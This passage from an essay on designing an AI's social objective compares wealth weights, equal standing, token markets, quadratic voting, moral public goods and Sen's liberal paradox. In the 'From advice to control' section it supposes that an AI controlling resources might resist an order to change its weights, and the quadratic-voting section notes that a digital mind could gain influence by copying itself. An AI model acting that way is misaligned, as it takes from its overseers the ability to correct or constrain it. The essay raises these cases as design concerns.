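Stanton points out that economists have no standard value for the elasticity, or even a standard range. But the uncertainty often doesn't affect the decision. Suppose an AI applied these weights to the ten people's bids, using wealth in place of income. The median person owns $10,000, so the nine poor people's bids would still add up to $4,389. The rich person's $9,950 would shrink to about $100 with an elasticity of 1 and to about $16 with 1.4. B would win in both cases, as it would with any elasticity above about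 0.18.

Weights can also correct for income differences twice. US agencies usually put one dollar value on preventing a death, whatever the victim's income. If an agency multiplied that value by 25 for someone with a tenth of the median income, that person's life would count 25 times as much as a typical one. The weights are meant for amounts that reflect what each person would pay. If willingness to pay for safety falls with income exactly as fast as the weights rise, the two effects cancel, and using one value for everyone already treats people equally. Critics of the 2023 guidance doubt that the effects cancel exactly.

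The guidance also left out the income that people stop earning when regulations redistribute. The argument for redistributing through taxes is based on this loss. Agencies could estimate it the way tax economists do, from how much taxable income falls when tax rates rise.

Xie, in *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, notes that the recommendations on weights survived a public comment period. After a change of president, the White House (2025) issued an executive order telling the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but doesn't give them a formula for weights.

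Britain has used weights for longer. When its government first applied a social cost of carbon to regulation in the early 2000s, it gave extra weight to damage in poor countries. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending, sets the elasticity at 1.3, so a pound counts about 20 times as much for someone with a tenth of the reference income as for someone with the reference income.

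### The World Bank memo

The best-known example of using unweighted dollar values is *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), an internal memo from December 1991 signed by the World Bank's chief economist. Summers asked whether the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to the least developed countries. His first reason was that the cost of unhealthy pollution depends on the earnings people lose through illness and death, so the pollution should go where wages are lowest. He called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable". The newsletter Left Business Observer credits the memo to both Summers and his colleague Lant Pritchett.

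Suppose a plant makes 100 people too ill to work for a year. They lose $5 million in wages in a country where people earn $50,000 a year, and $100,000 in a country where people earn $1,000. If moving the plant from the richer country to the poorer one costs $1 million, the move produces a net gain of $3.9 million, and an AI that added up unweighted dollars would recommend it.

With an elasticity of 1, a dollar counts 50 times as much in the poor country, so the harm is equal in both places and the move wastes $1 million. With an elasticity of 1.4, the harm in the poor country counts as about $24 million, so the move does far more harm than good. Measuring harm by lost wages also leaves out pain and counts the illness of a child or a retired person as zero.

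EnvJustice's *Lawrence Summers' principle* (2013) summarizes the reasoning with a phrase from the economist Joan Martinez-Alier, "the poor sell cheap". The phrase makes the calculation sound fairer than it is, because a sale requires a buyer to pay. Suppose the company would have to cover the $5 million in lost wages if the plant stayed where it was. It could offer each of the 100 people in the poor country $5,000 and, if they all freely accepted, still come out $3.5 million ahead after paying for the move. They might prefer that deal to having no plant. But the calculation produces the $3.9 million gain even if the company pays them nothing and never asks for their consent.

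Summers also argued that damage rises faster than pollution. Mokhiber and Weissman quote the memo's remark that some countries in Africa are "vastly underpolluted" compared with Los Angeles or Mexico City. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's income. If a ton of smoke does less harm in clean air than in an already polluted city, an AI that weighted everyone equally would also have a reason to move it to where the air is cleaner.

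Summers apologized after the memo leaked, and *The Economist* called its language "crass". The outrage is some evidence against adding up unweighted dollars, since few people would defend the conclusion once someone stated it plainly. But it doesn't show that equal weights would satisfy the critics. Many people would also object if a government dumped waste on a village without asking, even if the village was rich and the total harm was as small as possible.

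### From advice to control

Nordhaus and Yang needed a planner that wouldn't redistribute the world's income, so they gave poor people less weight. That also changed how the model treated crop failures, carbon prices and foreign aid. An AI designer who fears too much redistribution can instead keep the weights equal and limit the transfers the AI may make. People can read and debate such a limit, or relax it later, as Lang did by allowing transfers of 100 billion dollars a year.

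Designers should also expect an AI with equal weights to redistribute through whatever it controls. When money could go abroad in RICE only as technology transfers, the transfers were far larger than any technology program could use. An AI that ran a research budget or a hospital network might likewise favor poor regions or patients so heavily that the network no longer worked well as a hospital system. Equal standing requires some of this redistribution when an AI can't make direct transfers, as with the separate carbon prices, but how much is too much depends on what the AI is for.

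The numbers are harder to apply to AI. RICE gives everyone the same utility function, so it assumes away the problem of comparing different people. It measures well-being only by consumption, and it can't represent a person's right to refuse a toxic waste dump. An AI could use income-based weights for decisions about money, but they would be little help in comparing one person's religious freedom with another's wish for quiet.

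Models and circulars also only inform decisions made by people, who can ignore the advice or change the weights. The US government adopted its weights in November 2023 and ordered their removal less than fifteen months later. An AI that controlled resources directly might judge such an order by its current weights and resist it. Similarly, an AI with permanent wealth weights would oppose moving $95,000 to the nine poor people.

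## Markets in which everyone has the same budget

In the ten-person example, A wins the auction because one bidder has 92 percent of the money. If everyone had 109,000 dollars, the person who wants A would pay at most 1,085 dollars for it and the other nine would together pay about 47,800 dollars for B, so B would win. The auction rules would be the same, and A and B would still add the same amounts to people's utility. Someone who likes markets but dislikes the power of the rich could therefore keep the bidding and equalize budgets.

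### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin, who attacked Posner's claim that wealth is valuable in itself, also thought that nobody could define an equal share of resources without a market. Pomona College's lecture notes *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) explain his 1981 thought experiment. People start over on a desert island where nobody owns anything. Everyone gets the same number of tokens and uses them to bid for everything on the island. The result has to pass what Dworkin called the envy test, which requires that nobody would swap their bundle of goods for anyone else's, regardless of whether they feel envious.

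Giving everyone an identical share of every good would also pass the test, but it would suit almost nobody, because people want different things. An auction lets them have different bundles of equal value, where a good's value is what other people would have paid for it. In Pomona College's example, a tiny apartment in Manhattan could be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming. The person in the apartment has no complaint about its size, because many others wanted to live there and had to go without it.

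Supporters of ordinary markets accept much of this. The Mises Institute's *Dworkin and Free Market* credits Dworkin with accepting that consumers should be in charge but objects to his demand that everyone start with equal resources.

### Why nobody envies anyone

Dworkin drew on work by the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, as the *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian points out. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called a division of goods fair if nobody envies anyone else's bundle and no Pareto improvement is possible. A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes meets both conditions. It consists of a price for every good and a bundle for every person, such that:

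1. Everyone has the same budget.
2. Each person gets the bundle they like best among those they can afford.
3. The bundles add up to exactly the goods available.

Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 tokens each and are dividing 12 apples and 16 strawberries. Whatever the prices, Ann wants to spend 90 percent of her tokens on apples and the rest on strawberries, while Bob wants to spend 30 percent of his on apples and the rest on strawberries. Together they spend 120 tokens on apples and 80 on strawberries, so an apple costs 10 tokens and a strawberry costs 5.

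| | Apples | Strawberries | Cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 2 | 100 |
| Bob | 3 | 14 | 100 |
| Half of everything | 6 | 8 | 100 |

Ann doesn't envy Bob, because she could have bought his fruit and chose hers instead. Half of everything also costs 100 tokens, so neither does worse than they would with an even split.

No Pareto improvement is possible either, as in any competitive equilibrium. A bundle that Ann liked better would cost more than her 100 tokens, and one that Bob liked at least as much as his own would cost at least 100. The two bundles together would therefore cost more than 200 tokens, but all the fruit costs exactly 200.

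Nobody has to compare Ann's utility with Bob's, and a utility monster gets no more to spend than anyone else.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) defend this method in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* for cases in which a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. One of their conditions is that nobody's share should change when a person changes their bid for a good they don't get either way. Range normalization violates a similar condition, because an option the AI never chooses, such as option D earlier, can change the result.

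Varian thought his definition could be at most a minimal requirement for fairness, because it depends only on people's preferences and the total amount of goods. It leaves out who made the goods and who needs more of them to live a decent life.

### Expensive tastes and expensive needs

People with equal budgets can end up very unequally satisfied. Suppose Ann enjoys only plovers' eggs, which cost 10 tokens each, while Bob is happy with hens' eggs, which cost 1 token each. If both have 100 tokens, Ann can buy 10 eggs and Bob can buy 100. If each egg gives its owner the same pleasure, an AI would have to move about 82 of Bob's tokens to Ann to make them equally satisfied, leaving them with about 18 eggs each.

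This is equality of welfare. Arneson, in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, describes it as transferring resources among people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal. Dworkin rejected it because it gives people more for having expensive tastes and ignores what others lose. In the example, Bob loses most of his eggs because Ann likes rare ones.

Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, replies that many of Dworkin's arguments already assume that resources are what should be equal. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people don't choose all their expensive tastes, and that it is unfair to charge them for the ones they can't help having. His objection seems strongest for a person whose religion requires costly rituals, and weakest for someone who set out to acquire a taste for rare eggs. An AI would have trouble telling such cases apart,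 and people would have a reason to lie about them. Charging everyone the same prices avoids that problem but is somewhat unfair to people like the believer.

Illness and disability are a more serious problem for equal budgets. A person who has to spend half their budget on treatment would swap places with a healthy person, so the division fails the envy test. According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), Dworkin wanted a distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". He thought people should end up with less if they choose to work less or consume more, but not because they were born with a disability.

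His remedy was hypothetical insurance. The government works out how much cover people would buy, on average, if they didn't know whether they had a given condition. It then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefit to everyone who has the condition. Suppose ten people have 109,000 dollars each, and one of them needs treatment that costs 50,000. Full cover costs each person 5,000 dollars, so all ten have 104,000 left after the treatment. The scheme would probably pay Ann nothing for her plovers' eggs, because few people would buy insurance against developing an expensive taste.

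Pomona College objects that nobody actually chose the scheme's insurance policy and that the average policy might not cover a disabled person's needs. The second objection looks harder to answer. If money does little to relieve a condition, people have little reason to buy much insurance against it, so the scheme could pay least to some of the people who are worst off.

### Tokens instead of money

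An AI's designers usually can't redistribute the world's money. They could instead give everyone an equal amount of an artificial currency that can only buy influence over the AI's decisions. But because this currency has no other use, people bid differently with it than they would with money.

In the auction with equal wealth, the person who wanted A would pay only $1,085 of their $109,000, because they had better uses for the rest. If the ten people instead have 100 tokens each and can spend them only on A or B, everyone bids all their tokens. B wins by 900 to 100, and would win by the same margin if A saved a life, because equal token budgets produce a majority vote when there is only one issue.

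Tokens can show how much people care only when people choose among several issues. Even then, if each vote takes one token, people do best to concentrate their tokens on whichever issue they think they can decide. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, encourages them to spread their tokens out by requiring v² tokens for v votes on an issue. With 100 tokens, a person can cast 10 votes on one issue, 5 on each of four, or 1 on each of 100.

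The price is quadratic for the following reason:

1. Someone who already has v votes on an issue pays about 2v credits for one more, so the price of the next vote rises in proportion to v.
2. If a vote is equally likely to change the result on every issue, its benefit is proportional to how much the person cares about the issue.
3. People get the most from their credits when the benefit of the next vote, divided by its price, is the same on every issue. Someone who cares three times as much about one issue as another therefore buys three times as many votes on it.

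If v votes cost v³ credits, the next vote would cost about 3v² credits, so someone who cared nine times as much would buy only three times as many votes.

Suppose the ten people vote on A or B along with three other issues. The person who wants A cares about nothing else and buys 10 votes for it. If each of the other nine cares three times as much about each of the other issues as about B, they buy 1.9 votes each for B, and B wins by 17 to 10. If they care six times as much, they buy slightly less than one vote each, and A wins by 10 to 8.6. So one person can outvote nine if the nine care enough more about other issues.

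As in variance normalization, someone with one concern has ten times as much say on it as someone who cares equally about 100 issues. The credits still can't show whether one person's concerns are deeper than another's, because someone who cares a little about everything has as many credits as someone who cares desperately, and both will spend them all.

Collusion breaks quadratic voting because votes cost fewer credits when more people split the purchase. Suppose four friends each care about a different issue. Acting alone, each can cast 10 votes on their own issue. If they agree to each buy 5 votes on every issue, each issue gets 20 votes and nobody spends more credits. A hundred friends with a hundred issues could get 100 votes on each.

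Splitting an account also increases voting power under quadratic voting. One person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on an issue, but four accounts with 25 credits each can cast 20 in total. A digital mind could therefore gain influence by copying itself, even if the copies had to share the original's credits.

### Food banks that bid with shares

The charity Feeding America passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 it used a queue (Prendergast 2017, *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*). When a truckload became available, the charity offered it to the food bank that had received the least food relative to the number of poor people in its area. Every area therefore got about the same number of pounds of food per poor person. But three-quarters of the food banks' supplies came from elsewhere, and Feeding America knew little about what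 they already had. In a typical failure, it offered the Idaho food bank potatoes when its warehouse was full of them.

Prendergast, an economist, served on the committee that designed a replacement. Charging real money would have favored food banks in wealthy areas and those that were good at fundraising, and many directors distrusted markets altogether. One of them, John Arnold, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The committee settled on an artificial currency called shares, with these rules:

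- Each food bank gets shares in proportion to need, and can't exchange them for money.
- Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the winner pays its own bid.
- Every night, Feeding America hands the spent shares back out in proportion to need.
- Small food banks can borrow shares without interest, and several food banks can bid together and split a load.
- Food banks can bid negative amounts for most unpopular loads, which means that they receive shares for hauling the food away.

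Food banks have different budgets, but the budgets are roughly equal per poor person after the formula adjusts for how poor people are. So the system gives equal standing to the people who eat the food, although the food banks choose it.

Prendergast studied 64,570 auctions from 2005 to 2011. A pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, although the old queue had treated all pounds alike. A quarter of food banks received less than half as much food by weight as before, and another quarter received about twice as much, because some chose small amounts of expensive food and others chose large amounts of cheap food. The food banks that favored cheap food generally had fewer other supplies. They received 66 percent more cheap food than under the queue, and the amount of expensive food they received also rose by 10 percent. Better-supplied food banks left some of their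 shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

Total supply rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year, from the 200 to 220 million pounds a year that the queue had handled. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks that auctioned their own surplus. The committee had set up an appeals panel for food banks that felt unfairly treated, but none ever appealed. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

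These results are good evidence that the food banks knew things about their needs that the charity didn't. They are weaker evidence about hunger, because the data record pounds and prices, not meals. Other changes could explain part of the increase in supply.

### Seats in popular courses

Business students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School used to bid for courses with artificial money. They had to guess what each course would cost, and a student who guessed badly could end up with plenty of tokens and no courses. In 2013 Wharton replaced the auction with a system based on equal-income equilibrium, which Budish, Cachon and colleagues designed and tested (*Course Match*, 2017). Students report which courses and combinations they want. The software gives each student a budget, looks for prices at which demand matches the number of seats, and assigns everyone the best schedule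 they can afford. Students no longer have to guess prices, because the software in effect bids for them after the prices are set.

Course seats are harder to divide than strawberries because a seat can't be split. Suppose two students have 100 tokens each and both want the last seat in a course. At a price of 100 or less, both try to buy it, and at any higher price neither can. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that student can buy the seat at a price of 101. The computer therefore gives students slightly different budgets at random. Some students still envy others' schedules, but when two students have nearly equal budgets, removing a single course from the envied schedule would always end the envy. Second-year students get larger budgets than first-year students, which people at Wharton consider natural.

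Finding the prices takes a lot of computing. For about 1,700 students and 350 courses in spring 2014, seven servers ran for 48 hours, tried two million sets of prices and solved 4.5 billion scheduling problems. Budish and colleagues compared the results with the last year of the old auction:

| | Auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year students with none of the 20 most expensive courses, in the fall | 32% | 13% |
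| Second-year students with three or more of them | 5% | 0% |
| Students satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Students who thought the allocation was fair | 28% | 65% |

The survey figures count students who gave one of the top two ratings out of seven. The students and courses changed from one year to the next, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The old auction had also become so unpopular that almost any replacement might have pleased people. But the popular courses clearly became more evenly spread among students, whatever they thought of the system. *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) notes that several business schools have since switched from bidding to this method.

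### What changes with a more powerful AI

Food banks and business schools can keep their tokens separate from ordinary money, but this would be much harder for an AI whose decisions were worth a fortune to some people.

Suppose the ten people have 100 tokens each to spend on A or B, and may sell them. Each poor person would give up B for 513 dollars. The rich person can buy five people's tokens for less than 2,600 dollars, and A then wins 600 to 400. The four people who didn't sell lose B and get nothing in return. If the poor people expect A to win anyway, they might sell for a dollar each. A ban on sales would stop some people from making a trade they want, but it would protect the four who didn't sell.

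Even if nobody could transfer tokens, the rich person could pay others to spend theirs on A. Secret ballots discourage vote buying because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. But if people let personal AIs bid for them, the AIs might be able to prove to a buyer how they bid.

Saving works less well when decisions are rare. Prendergast thinks the food bank auctions worked partly because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that finds nothing it wants can wait. Feeding America also stops giving shares to any food bank that has saved 200,000. An AI that made thousands of decisions a year could work in much the same way. But if people are choosing an AI's permanent objective, they have nothing to save for afterward, so they would spend everything and the result would again be a majority vote. Letting people save in advance would favor the most patient. Under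 quadratic voting, someone who saved 100 credits a year for a century could cast 100 votes on the objective, while someone who had spent each year's credits could cast only 10.

Someone has to decide who gets a budget before bidding can start. Feeding America based its budgets on poverty figures, and Wharton gave larger ones to second-year students. The designers of a powerful AI would have to decide whether children, future generations and copied minds get budgets, and they couldn't settle this with an auction, because only people who already have tokens can bid.

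Including everyone could also make resources harder to use. Goldstein and Salib object to proposals to divide the resources of space equally among all present and future persons, because splitting ownership into tiny pieces makes deals expensive and lets any owner hold out for more money. They think medium-sized holdings tend to work best, even if whoever arrives first gets to claim them.

This is a good objection to giving everyone a sliver of every asteroid, but people with equal budgets could pool their tokens to bid for whole asteroids, as food banks do when they split a truckload. Even among food banks, though, joint bids made up no more than 2 percent of winning bids, with about three bidders in each. Getting millions of strangers to agree on a joint bid would be much harder.

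## Preferences about other people and the shared world

When a food bank wins a truckload of cereal, the other food banks can spend their shares on something else. But a powerful AI would also decide matters that affect everyone, such as the climate, the laws and how much forest survives. People also have preferences about other people's lives. They want strangers to have enough to eat, and some want neighbors of a different faith to stop practicing it.

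### Paying for what everyone gets

Suppose nine people live beside a polluted lake, and each dollar spent on cleaning it is worth 20 cents to each of them, or 1.80 dollars in total. If all nine pay 100 dollars, each gets a benefit worth 180 dollars, for a net gain of 80. Someone who pays nothing while the other eight pay gains 160. Whatever the others do, each person does better by keeping the money, so the lake stays dirty. Economists call this free riding. The pivotal mechanism can avoid it for a single yes-or-no decision, as long as nobody colludes.

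Charity has the same problem. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, 2026), from the research group Forethought, traces this observation to the economist Milton Friedman. He wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it. He thought people might all be willing to contribute, "provided everyone else did". Poverty relief is an example of what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a moral public good, an outcome that many people value for moral reasons and can all value once it exists, whether or not they helped pay for it.

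Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income. Each noble cares as much about the welfare of all the peasants combined as about their own.

A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times more about themselves than about any one peasant. A noble therefore values keeping a coin 100 times as much as giving it to a peasant. If a tax takes one coin from each of a thousand nobles and gives the coins to peasants, each noble still loses only one coin, but values the peasants' total gain ten times as much as that loss.

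To find the tax that nobles would like best, let a peasant's income be 1 and let each noble pay t to the peasants. A noble's utility is then

ln(10,000 − t) + ln(1 + t/1,000).

The first term is the noble's own welfare and the second is the average welfare of the peasants. The sum is largest when 10,000 − t = 1,000 + t, so t = 4,500. Nobles would therefore vote to hand over 45 percent of their income, even though they wouldn't give away any money individually. They would even slightly prefer a 90 percent tax on everyone, with the proceeds shared equally, to no tax.

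Nobles would support a tax but not give on their own across a wide range of concern for the peasants, so the example doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. They favor some tax if they care about the peasants at least a tenth as much as about themselves, but they start giving on their own only if they care 100 times as much about the peasants. The second threshold is a thousand times the first because there are a thousand nobles, and in a country with millions of taxpayers it would be millions of times the first. This is a good answer to Friedman's son David, who argued that if most people want to feed the hungry, someone charitable will do it without a government.

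Since the peasants want the tax too, it is a Pareto improvement. An AI that meets Harsanyi's assumptions must prefer it to no tax, even if each noble's weight is 10,000 times a peasant's. An AI that looked only at what people buy and give would never recommend it. So a sum with wealth weights and an actual market can disagree, and here the sum does better. (A noble who cares nothing for peasants would still object.)

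### A million galaxies

Davidson and colleagues apply the idea to a future in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with what Davidson and colleagues call "consensium", something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

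An owner who acts alone chooses the simulations, which they value at 1,000, over consensium, which they value at 1. If all the owners agree to choose consensium, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000,000. By their own standards they are all a thousand times better off, although they are still very selfish. But an owner who breaks the agreement gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, so every owner has a reason to cheat.

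The gain also depends on how many owners there are. If 100 people owned 10,000 galaxies each, an agreement would require them to give up simulations worth 10,000,000 for consensium worth 1,000,000, so they would refuse. Concentrated wealth can therefore prevent a moral public good even if the owners trust each other completely.

In a fuller version of the model, the world has 100 trillion dollars, and a person's utility is

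u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

Here x is what the person spends on ordinary needs, y is what they spend on their own simulations, and g is everyone's total spending on consensium. Either one dictator owns all the money, or 10 billion people own equal shares of it.

| | Ordinary needs | Simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | 400 dollars | Nearly 100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people acting alone | 4 trillion | 96 trillion | 0 |
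| 10 billion people who coordinate | 1 trillion | 0 | 99 trillion |

Each of the 10 billion people gets a utility of 260 when they act alone and 505 when they coordinate. Each person values simulations 5 billion times as much as consensium, so an agreement is worth joining only if it has more than 5 billion members.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that power should be widely spread, and that governments should be able to tax people for shared goods they vote for. Millions of independent states with no common tax would do as badly as the 10 billion people acting alone. An AI that controlled all the resources and weighted everyone equally would choose consensium without any tax. If the AI instead weighted people by wealth, and a dictator owned nearly everything, it would fill the universe with simulations of that dictator.

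### Contracts instead of taxes

A tax also takes money from people who don't value what it pays for. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts could avoid this. Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract needs every signature, one stubborn or careless person can block it, but if it needs only 900,000 out of a million, people can decline to sign and hope that enough others will.

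In the galaxy example, a person whose signature completes the deal gains about 899,000 on net. If 900,000 others have already signed, a person who signs loses 1,000 and achieves nothing. Signing therefore makes sense only if the chance that one's signature completes the deal is more than about 1/900 of the chance that the deal succeeds without it. Davidson and colleagues found that such contracts usually fail in groups of thousands to tens of millions of people unless the gains from trade are extremely large. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium so that nobody would include them in the deal, and if everyone did that, there would be nothing left to fund.

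They see one reason even a dictator might fund consensium. Evidential cooperation in large worlds starts from the idea that a huge universe may contain many beings who reason alike, so one being's choice is evidence about what the others choose. A dictator could then expect many distant beings to make the same choice, whether to fund consensium or to cheat. This removes free riding, but only for people who accept that way of making decisions.

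People can also coordinate on the wrong things. They might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly. Someone who values their own nation's benefit 100 times as much as consensium would do better to join 1 billion compatriots than all 10 billion people, because the global coalition is only ten times larger.

### When spreading power backfires

All these results assume that another unit of simulations or consensium is always worth as much as the last. Davidson and colleagues think this is plausible for extremely rich people, whose other wants are satisfied first, but they also tried other utility functions. The examples below use 1,000 units of resources, which belong either to a dictator or to 100 people with 10 units each. In these examples, x is private spending and g is total spending on the shared good.

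| Each person's utility | Dictator's spending on the shared good | 100 people acting alone | 100 people who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.02g | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| √x + 0.1√g | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| x up to a limit of 1, plus 0.005g | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Always gives 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With square roots, a dictator gives a larger share than 100 people acting alone, because one person's private wants are easier to satisfy than 100 people's. When private wants stop at one unit, the dictator also gives a larger share than the people who coordinate. The last row is probably closest to how people behave today, since donors who learn that a charity does far more good than they thought rarely give a much larger part of their income.

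Coordination helped or did no harm in every case that Davidson and colleagues checked, but spreading power sometimes reduced spending on the shared good. Their argument for taxation is therefore stronger than their argument for equality, though people have other reasons to keep power from a dictator.

### Trade between moral views

People who disagree about what a good future looks like may also gain by making deals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example of this kind of deal, known as moral trade. Annie wants people to recycle, and Bob hates litter. He starts recycling, she stops dropping litter in return, and both think the world has improved.

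The gains can be very large when groups want different resources. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the small group could have every other reachable galaxy. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on such divisions, estimates that people with everyday values could get 99 percent of what they want from 1 percent of the cosmos, while people with more ambitious values could get 99 percent of what they want from the rest.

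In that case, each side's starting wealth hardly matters, because the majority would sell distant galaxies cheaply, even if the small group began with very little. But the deal fails if people's everyday values come to demand more resources. People might tell their AIs to make as much money as possible, or want more galaxies than their neighbors have. The essay gives an outcome like this only about a 5 percent chance.

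When both sides value each additional galaxy as much as the last, trade achieves much less. If each side starts with half the universe, it can at most double what it has, and only if one use of a galaxy is nearly ideal for both. A hundredfold gain would need a use nearly ideal for 100 views at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who both want the universe full of worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

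The choice between wealth weighting and equal standing therefore matters most for views on which more is always better. Suppose 10 percent of people hold such a view and together own 1 percent of the wealth. They would get about 1 percent of what they want under wealth weighting and about 10 percent under equal standing, and trade would do little to close the gap.

Threats can destroy even large gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he loses resources to projects he doesn't value. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would rather Alice had never existed, which is not true of an ordinary trading partner.

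Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future by some people's standards. If 99 percent of resources do good and 1 percent do harm, and each harmful unit counts 100 times as much as a good one, the total value is slightly below zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to those who make them. They aren't sure that everyone would agree to laws against threats, or that such laws would last. An AI that treated Bob's payment as proof of a beneficial deal would encourage threats, whatever weights it used.

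### Wishes about how others live

Suppose one of the nine poor people practices a religion, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. The rich person dislikes it and would gain 0.01 if it stopped. The stakes are the same as with A and B, so an AI that acted on total willingness to pay would ban the religion, even if all nine poor people practiced it.

An actual trade again protects the believer only if the believer starts with the right to practice. If the rich person starts with the right to forbid the religion, the believer has to pay 10,050 dollars for permission to practice, which is more than the believer owns.

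With equal weights, the AI allows the religion, because it matters more to the believer (0.05) than a ban does to the rich neighbor (0.01). But if the other eight poor people also dislike the religion and would each gain 0.01 from a ban, the total gain is 0.09 and the AI bans it. The believer would also lose a vote, nine to one. Equal weights can therefore protect a person from one rich neighbor, but not from many neighbors who mildly disapprove.

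Hanson would count the rich person's wish. Some people don't want deals to serve racists, and in *Efficient Isn't Moral* he replies that the offense these objectors take counts too. If enough people object to racists getting what they want, deals won't give racists much of it. A reader added that private conduct is expensive to police, and that people usually care more about their own private lives than others care about stopping them.

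That reply works reasonably well among people who are about equally rich. But if the rich person would gain 0.01 from a rule that humiliates others, and each victim would lose 0.05, it takes 21 victims with 10,000 dollars each to outweigh the rich person when people are weighted by wealth, and only one when they are weighted equally.

Harsanyi wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum of people's utilities. He reasoned that adding up utilities expresses goodwill toward everyone, and that goodwill toward one person is no reason to help that person hurt another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise suggests, in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), that an AI should give sadism and envy zero weight.

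Many wishes about other people aren't malicious, though. The townspeople in Masley's example who voted against the mosque thought it would help send people to hell, so they may have meant well. Another test, from Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, might apply here. Like Yudkowsky, Harsanyi would count the preferences people would have if they knew more. To apply this test to the mosque, an AI would have to decide which religion is true.

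A simpler rule would ignore everyone's concern for others, kind or unkind. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, supports this rule because including these concerns counts the same welfare more than once. If Ann has five friends who care about her as much as they care about themselves, a benefit to her would then count six times, while the same benefit to someone with no friends would count once. Anyone who believes in equal standing therefore has a strong objection to including these concerns.

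But the rule affects the two families differently. With equal weights, the peasants' own gains are enough to justify taxing the nobles. The rule removes the case for the tax under wealth weights, because a coin counts the same whoever holds it and the nobles' concern was the only reason to help the peasants. The rule would also discard concerns that most people consider reasonable. *Aggregation* calls all preferences about what happens to others "nosy", including not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb.

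### Sen's liberal paradox

An AI's designers could instead guarantee each person some decisions that nobody else's preferences can affect. If you want pink walls, for example, you should have them, even if most people would rather your walls were white. Sen (1970) used this example to explain the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal, then showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a tiny guarantee of this kind can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

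His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
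| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The argument takes three steps:

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so nobody reading is better than Prude reading.
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so Lewd reading is better than nobody reading.
3. Both of them prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so Prude reading is better than Lewd reading.

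The three judgments form a cycle. If an AI respects both people's rights, Lewd gets the book, although both would rather Prude read it. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two choices in Sen's example aren't independent, because at most one person can read the book. But the conflict can also arise when each has a copy. If each decides for themselves, Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, although both might prefer the reverse.

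A weighted sum never lets this circle arise, because it always follows unanimous preferences. The price is that it can't guarantee both people's rights. Suppose each person's first choice has a utility of 1, the second 0.5 and the last 0:

| Weights | What the AI chooses | Whose choice it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | Prude reads | Prude's |
| Prude 100, Lewd 1 | Nobody reads | Lewd's |
| Prude 1, Lewd 100 | Prude reads | Prude's |

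No positive weights can make the AI give Lewd the book. Wealth affects whose private life the AI interferes with, but equal weights don't stop the interference. To protect both people, the designers have to reject Harsanyi's third assumption or stop counting some preferences.

Defenders of markets can reply that both people should have their rights and be free to trade. Lewd could promise not to read the book if Prude reads it, and both would be happier. This reconciles freedom with unanimity if both keep their word, but someone would have to check that Prude was reading, and enforcing such deals might intrude on private life more than the original quarrel did.

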